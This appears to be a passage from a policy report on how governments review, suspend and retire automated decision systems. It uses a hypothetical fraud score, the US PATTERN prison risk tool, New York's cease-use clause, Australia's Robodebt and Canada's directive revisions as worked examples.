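A system's mistakes can also go unnoticed when investigators check only the cases it flags. The original fraud score flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and misses another 1,000 frauds among the 95,000 claims it does not flag. Suppose a new kind of fraud then appears that the score does not detect, raising the number of missed frauds to 2,500. The score now catches 29% of fraud instead of 50%. But investigators who look only at flagged claims will still find 1,000 frauds in 5,000 investigations, so the monthly figures will not show the decline.

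Retraining on the agency's own results can make this worse, because the new training data would include none of the new frauds and the updated model could not learn from them. The records can also exaggerate differences between groups. If two districts have the same fraud rate of 2%, but the agency investigates 1,000 random claims in one and 200 in the other, it will find about 20 frauds in the first and four in the second. A model trained with every uninvestigated claim labeled as honest could then predict a much higher fraud rate in the first district.

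The remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims regardless of score. If the agency checked 1,000 unflagged claims at random, it would expect to find about 11 frauds before the new scheme appeared and about 26 afterwards. The selection must be random because, if officers picked the claims themselves, a rise might only mean they had become better at picking fraudulent ones.

If the agency can still investigate only 5,000 claims, it has to drop 1,000 flagged ones to make room for the random checks, and those might contain up to 200 frauds. It will also check nearly a thousand honest people it has no reason to suspect. A quick check of existing records would bother them less than an interview, but it would also miss more fraud. The agency should not suspend anyone's payments during a random check.

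A small random sample is better at finding a large rise in missed fraud than at measuring the score's detection rate. Among 2,250 random claims, only about 45 would be fraudulent. If the score had flagged 36 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 89%. The agency can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are more likely, and adjusting for the uneven sampling. It should still check some claims with very low scores, because a new kind of fraud may appear there.

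### How many cases a review needs

An agency that properly investigates every flagged claim can count its false positives. But some systems flag more people than the agency can investigate, and others stop payments without an investigation. In those cases, the agency has to determine which claimants in a random sample are honest and count how many of them the software flagged.

Suppose it wants to know whether the false positive rate has risen from 5% to 7% since the last review. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of verified honest claimants it needs in each period is

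n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two standards. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so halving the change the agency wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases it needs.

An office that verifies 500 honest claimants a year would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 7% in an annual review. Even if its samples showed exactly those rates, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of five. An official who reads "no statistically significant change" in such a review might conclude that the system is stable, when the office has checked too few cases to tell.

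The office has several ways to do better:

| Approach | Verified honest claimants needed |
|---|---|
| Compare two periods, looking for a change in either direction | 2,200 in each |
| Look only for a rise | 1,740 in each |
| Compare with a launch test so large that the original rate is almost certain | 1,030 in the new period |
| Look only for a doubling, from 5% to 10% | 430 in each |

The office can therefore use its 500 cases to look for a doubling of the error rate. If five offices use the same software and each verifies 500 people, they could combine their results to detect the smaller rise. The combined results would still not reveal a problem at one office or among a small group of claimants. Before launch, the agency should decide what size of change would matter and budget for enough checks to find it.

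### The federal prison risk tool

The US Justice Department has had plenty of data for its reviews of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison, and rates each person minimum, low, medium or high risk. It has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. At the end of 2024, 141,209 people in federal prison had a PATTERN rating, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026).

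The rating affects how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn another five, which adds up to 120 extra days over 24 such periods. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026, adds that people at medium or high risk must petition the warden before using their credits.

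The First Step Act of 2018 requires the department to review, validate and publish the tool every year. Under 18 USC 3631, the Attorney General must also update it so that unwarranted disparities, including those between demographic groups, "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired outside consultants to carry out the reviews.

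The Federal Bureau of Prisons began using the risk assessment tool PATTERN in January 2020. The first review a year later, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found mistakes in how the developers had built it. For example, each day of work in a prison industry was counted in the development data as a separate completed work programme. When the consultants corrected the data, 37 of the tool's 60 possible item weights changed. A provisional corrected version would have moved 4% to 5% of prisoners across the line between lower and higher risk. The bureau also had to reassess 1,745 people because of typing errors in the published scoring instructions.

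Staff, who still filled in the forms by hand, were also making mistakes. In November 2020, more than 20% of prisoners had a recorded risk level that differed from the one a computer calculated. A revalidation alone would have missed this problem, because the consultants measure accuracy with scores that a computer calculates from old records, not the scores staff recorded. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

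### Accurate, but not equally for everyone

The later reviews found that PATTERN predicts reoffending well. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, has stayed at about 0.75 or higher.

| Review published | Prisoners studied, by year of release | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2014–2017 | 0.75–0.79 |
| March 2023 | 2018 | 0.76–0.78 |
| August 2024 | 2019 | 0.745–0.776 |

Reoffending rates also differ widely between risk levels. In the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), 9.6% of men rated minimum risk on the general scale were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years, compared with 77.5% of men rated high risk. About 30% of men moved to a lower general risk level while in prison, and they reoffended less than those who stayed at the same level.

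But people in different groups reoffend at different rates even when they have the same score. In the 2024 review, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, so the tool overestimated their risk relative to white men's. For Black women the gap was 7.9 points. The tool underestimated the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points, and on the violent scale it underestimated Black men's risk by 4.9 points.

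The gap for Black men has grown. On the general scale, the 2021 review found no statistically significant gap for men released in 2014 and 2015, a 2-point gap for those released in 2016, and a 3-point gap for those released in 2017. Changes in arrest rates may explain part of this trend, because PATTERN counts an arrest as reoffending even if no conviction follows. Those changes can't fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the data used to develop the tool.

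The 2021 review found the largest differences in the middle of the scale, near the cutoff for earning the extra five days, so these averages understate the problem there. At the cutoff, Black and Hispanic women were about 10 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score.

The prison bureau's consultants could see how often both high-risk and low-risk people were arrested, because nearly everyone in these studies left prison whatever their score. The fraud agency, by contrast, sees outcomes only for people it flagged. With more than 35,000 men in the 2024 review, the consultants also had enough cases to detect small differences, but deciding what to do about them was harder.

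### What changed and why use continued

Before the first review, the developers had removed two items, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, that people believed worsened racial disparities. In 2022 the department adopted a corrected version, 1.3. It told the public that this version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias, according to Connecticut Public (2022).

The Attorney General also raised the line between low and medium risk on the general scales. For example, women who scored from 35 to 38 moved from medium to low. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that this made more people eligible for the extra credits and reduced nearly all the racial disparities in eligibility. But moving the line could not change what a given score means for different groups. At the end of 2024, 59%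 of Black prisoners had a medium or high rating, compared with 35% of white prisoners, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. That difference alone does not prove bias, because groups can differ in their real rates of reoffending. The comparison of people with the same score is better evidence.

The department kept using PATTERN partly because the First Step Act requires a risk assessment system, so a review could lead to a different tool but not to having none. The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review also gives several reasons for not replacing it quickly. Professional standards for testing call for further study of differences between groups, but do not require an organisation to discard a test because of them. Changing the points PATTERN assigns to help one group could make it less accurate for another, since it overestimates some groups' risk and underestimates others'.

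The most direct correction would adjust scores by race. For women released in 2014 and 2015, matching the general scale's predictions to those for white women would have meant subtracting 6.1 points from Black women's scores and adding 15.9 to Native American women's. This would raise questions under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and it would keep some Native American women in prison longer because of their race.

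These were good reasons to keep the tool while looking for a better one, but they became less persuasive as the gap grew. The consultants have explored other statistical methods, and the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to measure convictions instead of arrests. Yet version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026, according to GAO. The Act never defined how large a disparity would require a change. If the department had set a limit of five points between groups with the same score, the gap found in the 2021 review would already have exceeded it.

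The reviews are also slow. The 2024 review covered people who left prison by September 2019, nearly five years earlier, because the consultants followed each person for three years and then needed time to analyze the data. They found similar racial differences after one year of follow-up, so the department could use one-year results as an early warning.

Everyone in these studies had left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the reviews can't show whether the tool, and the credits that depend on it, have changed how people behave. The reviews also tested a slightly different version of the tool from the one now in use. According to the 2024 review, the prison bureau counts people on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as taking part, but the validated version does not.

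The next review was supposed to include the first people released after PATTERN came into use. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no PATTERN review later than August 2024. The reviews are meant to be annual, but the gaps between them had already grown from 11 months to 15 and then 17. The separate duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

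PATTERN stays in use when a review is late, so the department faces few consequences for the delay. If permission to use the tool lapsed instead, low-risk prisoners might lose their extra credits because the department was late. Congress could give every eligible prisoner the higher credit rate until the department publishes an overdue review. That would give the department a strong reason to finish on time without penalizing prisoners for the delay.

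## Deciding whether to stop using a system

Even a review that finishes on time is of little use unless an official acts on it and decides what happens to the system. Ending its use is only one of the options.

### Five outcomes of a review

| Outcome | When it fits | What happens to the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The system is lawful, still beats the baseline and treats groups acceptably | Investigators use it until the next review |
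| Continue with conditions | It has a fault that the agency can safely fix while using it | Investigators use it, but the agency must start random checks within three months |
| Narrow the use | It works for some people or decisions and not for others | Investigators use it only on claims from employees |
| Suspend | A serious fault seems likely and the agency needs time to check | Officers choose cases themselves for three months |
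| Retire | It is unlawful, beyond repair or no better than the alternative | Officers or a different tool choose cases permanently |

Reviewers who look only at the average can miss the need to narrow a system's use. Suppose 20% of the 5,000 claims that the score flags are still fraudulent, as at launch. Of these claims, 4,000 come from employees and include 960 frauds, while 1,000 come from self-employed people and include only 40. Officers without the score find fraud in 10% of the cases they choose. If they chose 1,000 self-employed claims to replace the flagged ones and did equally well, they would find 100 frauds instead of 40, and the agency would investigate 60 fewer honest people.

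Suspending a system makes sense when the harm this prevents, on average, exceeds the loss from switching to another process and back. The five-year system described earlier gains 2 a year if it is good and loses 8 a year if it is bad. Suppose new evidence cuts the probability that it is good to 0.6. Running it would then do an average of 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 units of net harm a year, or 0.5 during a three-month check. If the loss from switching is 0.3, the agency should suspend the system, but if the loss is 1, it should keep the system running and check it faster.

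A condition for continued use needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. An agency told to "improve fairness" with no deadline can keep using the system as before.

### The American stopping rules

OMB gives federal agencies three reasons to stop using high-impact AI. An agency must "safely discontinue" a use that is missing any of the minimum safeguards, unless it has a waiver. It must have a plan to stop using AI that is not performing at an appropriate level until it fixes the problem. And it must stop using the AI altogether if it cannot properly mitigate the risks.

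The first rule is the easiest to enforce, because an outsider can see whether a system has an appeal process. But it covers only safeguards, so a system with a very high error rate would comply if it had all of them. The other two rules cover results, but they let the agency decide what performance is "appropriate" and what mitigation is "proper". If detected frauds fell from 1,000 to 550, an agency that wanted to keep its fraud score could still call 550 appropriate, because the officers once found only 500.

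### New York's cease-use clause

New York State enacted a much blunter rule, which as of February 2026 was due to expire in July 2028. If an impact assessment found that a tool produced "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using the tool and any information it had produced. Investigators using a fraud-scoring tool, for example, would have had to stop using existing scores as well as stop producing new ones. The New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* contains two versions of the rule, an earlier one that applied to state agencies and a later one that applied to government agencies. Neither version defined bias or set a threshold for it.

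Without a definition, almost any useful tool could fail. Suppose a score looks for overpayments in two groups of 1,000 claimants, and overpayments are twice as common in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 200 | 100 |
| Overpaid claimants flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly paid claimants flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 800 = 12.5% | 50 / 900 = 5.6% |

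In both groups, the score catches half the overpayments and half of its flags are correct. But a correctly paid person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the agency wrongly flagged only 44 people in group A, the false positive rates would match. But then 69% of flags in group A would be correct, compared with 50% in group B, so a critic could say the score was biased against group B.

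The conflict follows from how the measures relate to each other. If b is the share of a group that is overpaid, d the share of overpayments the score catches and v the share of flags that are right, then the false positive rate is

d × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v.

Suppose a score catches the same share of the people it is meant to find in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each. If those people make up a larger share of one group than of the other, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone it is meant to find. Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for Smart Check, and New York's clause didn't specify which ones agencies should choose.

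A fair tool can also fail a test by chance. The law required testing across 13 characteristics, from race to lawful source of income. If an agency tested each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair tool would have a 49% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests were independent. The real figure would be somewhat lower because characteristics such as race and ethnicity overlap.

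The same section also required agencies to outline mitigations for differences in performance between groups. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that agencies could correct some differences without stopping use of the system, but they didn't say how to distinguish those differences from bias.

The clause also gave agencies a reason not to test thoroughly for bias. An agency could conduct its own assessment, and someone responsible for human review of the tool signed it. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 10% in another. An agency that tests the tool on 430 honest claimants from each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it tests only 100 from each, the chance falls to about 27%, and an agency that misses the difference can truthfully report that it found no significant bias.

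Finally, the clause did not require comparing the score with the decisions officers would make without it. If officers working alone would wrongly flag 15% of group A and 5% of group B, they would treat the groups less equally than the score in the table does. An order to stop using the score would then increase inequality between the groups.

### The case for a strict clause

The best argument for New York's approach is that agencies tend to keep using a system when the choice is theirs. The US Justice Department, for example, kept using its prison risk tool, PATTERN, while reviews showed a growing racial gap that Congress had told it to reduce. A rule requiring the department to stop would at least have made someone find an alternative or ask Congress for an exception.

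A strict clause banning biased results also protects people who have no say in an agency's decisions. Without one, a manager could weigh unfair treatment against savings, and might decide that saving €2 million justifies a few hundred extra investigations of immigrants.

A clause can also encourage care before launch. Suppose an agency would lose 10 units of value if it had to stop using a system. If an independent tester has an 80% chance of detecting the system's bias, the agency's expected loss is 8, which gives it good reason to find and fix the bias before signing a contract. If the agency runs the small test itself, the chance of detection is 27% and the expected loss is only 2.7. The clause therefore works much better when the agency does not control the test.

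New York could have kept the mandatory stop and fixed most of its faults. Before launch, each agency would publish one main measure of fairness and a limit, such as a gap of three percentage points in false positive rates. Someone outside the programme would test enough people to detect a gap of that size. A clear breach would suspend the system automatically, unless the process that would replace it was more unequal. Failing to complete the test on time would also count as a breach, so an agency would gain nothing by avoiding the test.

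### What has ended systems in practice

Governments have cancelled many systems without having a rule of this kind. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned a system. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in nine it ended after a pilot or test, and in three it ended during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

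Most systems ended for several reasons at once:

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
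| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The list does not include scheduled review. The 12 government reviews came from bodies such as inspectors general, privacy commissioners, a Senate committee and Poland's audit office, and almost all coincided with critical media coverage. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action were city councils passing bans, so that figure overstates the role of the courts. Cost has no category of its own, although it may have contributed to some of the doubts about effectiveness.

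Some of those doubts may also have come from planned evaluations. For example, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out. Their findings contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system, which is close to how a scheduled review should work.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against systems run by governments and companies. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, usually without being forced to by a court or a new law. Publicity could lead to a quick decision. Oregon's human services department had been testing a child-welfare tool for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop.

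Courts were much slower. In Arkansas, a formula cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and three years passed before the state abandoned it. In Idaho, a state formula cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. Few claimants could pay for that themselves, so a government that relies on lawsuits to end bad systems depends on charities and legal aid offices to sue.

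Neither study can show how often scheduled reviews lead agencies to stop using systems. Both teams found cases largely through news reports, public documents and experts' recommendations, so they would probably have missed an agency that quietly retired a poor tool after its annual review. Johnson and colleagues also looked specifically for cases in which critics had demanded an end to the system. Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020, when few agencies had to hold scheduled reviews. The studies are better evidence that governments lacked such reviews than that the reviews fail.

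More recent cases suggest that a planned decision point can lead governments to abandon a system. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot it had designed to test the model, and a few American agencies retired or withdrew high-impact systems when the April 2026 deadline arrived.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt shows how long a harmful system can stay in use when no warning leads to a decision to stop it. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on it in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

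The department had compared its records with tax records for years. Officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, and asked employers for details if the claimant could not explain them. Under Robodebt, software sent people instructions to explain a mismatch online. If they didn't reply or couldn't provide acceptable evidence, the software divided the income their employer had reported evenly across the period of employment the employer had given, often the whole tax year, and used the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

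Take a student on an invented benefit that pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She works for six fortnights over the summer at $2,600 each, earning $15,600, and claims nothing during that time. For the other 20 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives the full benefit. If her employer reports only the annual total, the calculation goes as follows:

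- $15,600 / 26 = $600 of supposed income each fortnight
- ($600 − $150) × 0.5 = $225 of supposed overpayment each fortnight
- $225 × 20 = $4,500 of supposed debt

Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $4,950. The student owes nothing, because she earned all her income in fortnights when she was not on benefit. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have found no debt. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, singles out students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

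Even a person who replied could trigger the averaging without warning, by logging in and confirming an annual total that was correct. Many others never saw the letter, because the department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier and used the addresses it had on file. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

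### Warnings before and after launch

Human Services set out the idea in June 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. That November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Social Security Act based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, ministers received a document saying the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

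Cabinet approved a package of measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled the Social Services staff who were preparing the proposal.

Officials had several later chances to stop:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
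| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people contact the department | Human Services launches the full online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | News reports describe people with plainly wrong debts | Human Services pauses the system to improve it, while ministers defend it |
| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
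| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for a debt that a claimant is challenging in court | Human Services recalculates her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and seeks advice from the Solicitor-General |

The pilot results alone should have convinced the department not to launch the system in full. If 60% of people don't respond and the software averages their income, most debts will be based on averaged income. The department still went from about 1,000 people in the last part of its limited release to sending 20,000 letters a week.

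### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining Robodebt in early 2017. Social Services first gave him a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and told him that Human Services had since changed its process to let people correct the tax data. But the plan had always included that step. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second senior official had intentionally misled him.

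In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report. The department resumed the system, and ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

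The Ombudsman's investigation was the closest Robodebt came to an independent review, and it made the system harder to stop. The Ombudsman relied too much on explanations from the people whose work he was examining. He could have learned more by choosing at random 200 debts calculated by averaging income and comparing them with payslips or bank records. Officials could still have argued about the law, but would have found it much harder to defend the debts as accurate.

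### Why Robodebt continued and how it ended

Human Services still knew how to review files by hand, so it could have returned to the old process. Stopping would have meant giving up most of the promised savings, although those were already disappearing as the department hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries. It would also have raised the question of what to do about the debts the department had already collected.

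The tribunal rulings show another reason. A claimant who won got only their own debt corrected, and others with the same problem didn't hear about first-level rulings because they were not published. The department was supposed to refer important rulings to Social Services, which could appeal. An appeal might have settled the law for everyone, but the department let individual claimants win and went on using averaging against the rest.

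Two Federal Court cases forced a decision. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. On November 19, 2019, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

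In May 2020, the government received further advice that it was bound to lose a class action over robodebt. It then promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel another $1.751 billion of debts. It settled the class action that November, and claimants received about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* reports that the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $60 million to run the scheme and up to $13.5 million in legal costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on June 23, 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the compensation averages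 about $3,800 each.

The Royal Commission was dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and other institutions meant to check the government had done nothing to hinder Robodebt, according to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address many of these failures. They would require officials to help the Ombudsman, publish important tribunal rulings, and either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not. They also propose a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

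None of the recommendations sets a condition under which an agency must stop using an automated system. A simple addition would require the agency to suspend a system when a tribunal has rejected its method in, say, three cases, until the agency wins an appeal or changes the method. This rule would sometimes interrupt a lawful system because three tribunal members had made the same mistake. But a few months of delayed debt collection would do much less harm than Robodebt did.

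### A process to fall back on

An agency that stops using a system still has to make the decisions the system used to make. Suppose software approves 20,000 pension payments a month, and an officer needs 15 minutes to approve each one. Without the software, the agency needs 5,000 hours of work a month, or 40 officers working 125 hours each. If it has kept only ten trained officers, 15,000 pensioners will miss their payments in the first month. The agency could avoid this by paying existing pensioners the same amount as before while officers handle new claims. This will overpay some people, so the agency should decide beforehand whether it will ask for that money back.

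OMB's instruction to discontinue AI "safely" presumably covers planning of this kind, but an agency can't tell from the written plan alone whether it will work. To test the plan, the agency could switch the software off in one office for a week each year and measure how long the queue gets. This would also keep officers in practice and give the next review a new baseline estimate.

### Correcting past decisions

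Switching off a system does nothing for the people it has already harmed. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where owners abandoned a system after using it, the owners did not reconsider its past decisions. One exception was in Britain in 2020, when exam boards replaced algorithm-adjusted grades with teachers' assessments after protests. Under the Idaho settlement, people whose care the formula had cut kept their original budgets.

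An agency that waits for people to complain would miss most of the errors. Suppose it made 20,000 refusals with faulty software and 5% of them were wrong. If one in ten of the 1,000 wrongly refused people appeals, the agency will correct 100 cases. Reopening every file, at 30 minutes each, would take nearly seven officers a full year and could correct most of the other 900. If that is too expensive, the agency can start with the groups and circumstances in which the fault was most common.

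An agency can correct a system's past decisions only if it recorded which version of the software handled each case and what it recommended. It also has to trace where the results went, because a false fraud flag may have reached another department or become training data for the next model. New York's ban on using information from a discredited tool was sensible for this reason, though an agency should keep a sealed copy so that people can prove what happened to them.

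### Paying for the harm

Returning the money does not undo all the harm of a wrong decision. A family that missed its rent may have borrowed at high interest or lost its home. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners paid no compensation, and none paid any for harm such as distress. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over their home care, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. The Dutch government, by contrast, paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

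Flat payments are fast and don't require people to prove their losses, but they give too little to those who suffered most. An agency could pay everyone a basic sum automatically and let people with larger losses apply for more. The basic sum should not depend on an application, because people who have moved, are ill or no longer trust the agency are the least likely to apply. In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful suspensions of their welfare payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The government presumably knows whose payments it suspended, so it could pay at least a basic amount without waiting for applications.

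Compensation can also reduce the benefits that people still receive, because the payment may count as income. Australia needed a special law to prevent this for Robodebt's victims. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the law would exempt the money from both tax and income tests. Parliament passed it in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), almost seven years after the government agreed to stop relying on income averaging alone.

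## How the requirements themselves are changed

When governments revise launch and review requirements, they can close gaps that earlier systems exposed, but they can also remove a duty before any agency has had to carry it out.

### Fixed rules and scheduled revision

A fixed rule stays in place until somebody decides to change it, so a department planning a three-year project and its supplier both know what the department will have to show at the end. But a badly written rule can last for years because nobody is responsible for reviewing it. Scheduled revision makes someone responsible, though it also gives opponents of a rule a regular chance to weaken it.

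The best interval between reviews of a requirement depends on how quickly evidence about it arrives. Suppose a new testing rule takes effect in January, and a department starts a project that month. It might launch the system a year later and need another year of live cases to learn whether the tests predicted the system's errors. Reviewers who examine the rule after six months can find out whether departments understand it, but it is too early for them to tell whether it works.

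Whoever revises a requirement must also decide how it applies to systems approved under the old rule. Exempting them takes little work, but it leaves the oldest systems with the weakest safeguards. Applying the new rule immediately may force an agency to switch off a useful system because its paperwork is unfinished. A transition period avoids both problems if it is long enough for the agency to do the work. For example, a department with 24 systems and two assessors needs a year if each system takes one assessor a month.

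When Canada amended its directive in April 2023, it gave departments until April 25, 2024 to make existing systems meet the new measures, but only until October 2023 for systems developed or bought from April 25, 2023 (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). A department that bought a system one day before that cutoff therefore had about six more months to comply. The shorter deadline for new systems makes sense because a system is easier to change during design than after launch.

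### Why Canada stopped reviewing its directive every six months

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019 with a clause requiring a review every six months. By April 2023, the Treasury Board secretariat had finished three reviews instead of the eight required on that schedule.

Bitar and colleagues explain why the schedule failed. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the government's use of AI had changed significantly. Departments were adopting automated decision systems slowly, so there was little experience to learn from. Frequent changes also made it harder for departments and the public to plan. The team in charge of the directive was almost always working on a review, sometimes two at once, so it had less time to help departments follow the rules.

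In 2023, the government moved to a two-year review cycle and let its Chief Information Officer request an earlier review for urgent issues. This is better than a short fixed interval because it separates routine revision from emergencies.

Two years may still be too short to judge the latest changes. The government amended the directive again on June 24, 2025 and gave existing systems a year to comply. With two years between reviews, the fifth review should produce its changes around June 2027. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives the planned timetable for the fourth review, with consultation until January 2025, approvals that winter and publication in late spring. If the fifth review follows the same timetable, consultation will end in January 2027, when those systems will have had to comply for only about six months.

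### What the Canadian reviews added

The first review led to amendments in 2021 that mainly clarified existing requirements and strengthened transparency and quality checks. The second produced guidance on interpreting the directive.

The third review's amendments, made in 2023, extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Bitar and colleagues argued for the change by citing journalists who had revealed that the government used automated tools to shortlist candidates in a campaign to diversify its senior ranks. They also found that the word "recommend" in the old text had confused departments about which systems the directive covered.

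The same amendments that required publication before launch also strengthened the rules on testing for bias. The old text required departments to test a system's data. Bitar and colleagues had proposed testing the model too, because a model can add bias of its own. The amendments did not include a right to opt out of automated decisions. Bitar and colleagues thought such a right might become desirable for some uses, but wanted more research first.

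The June 2025 amendments followed a consultation with experts inside and outside government. One aim was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*. That was sensible, because departments had published so few assessments. The draft amendments also added duties at the lowest impact level.

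The impact questionnaire also grew, from 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation after the 2023 review to 65 and 41 by May 2026. New questions can change the impact level of a system that has not changed. For example, a system with 60 of 120 possible risk points is at 50%, which is Level II. If a new version of the questionnaire adds 20 possible points and the system gets 12 of them, it has 72 of 140, or 51%, which is Level III. A person must then make every final decision, and the department may have to hire officers to do it. This stricter requirement is reasonable if the new questions have uncovered a real danger, but the department should still get time to prepare unless the danger is urgent.

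All these changes were to a directive, which the government can rewrite without Parliament. A law would be harder to weaken, although New York's experience shows that a statute can go out of force even faster than a directive. In 2026, the Treasury Board proposed stronger transparency duties for automated decisions as part of a review of the Privacy Act, according to Gowling WLG's *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act*.

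### New York's duties, enacted and repealed twice

New York has twice required impact assessments and human review, and twice repealed the requirements before they applied.

| Act | Signed | Effect on the two duties | Planned start of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7543-B (Chapter 674 of 2024) | December 21, 2024 | Created them | December 21, 2025 |
| S822 (Chapter 96 of 2025) | February 14, 2025 | Repealed them | None |
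| S7599-C (Chapter 711 of 2025) | December 2025 | Restored assessments, with a weaker form of human review | December 12, 2026 |
| S8831 (Chapter 86 of 2026) | February 13, 2026 | Repealed the restored duties | None |

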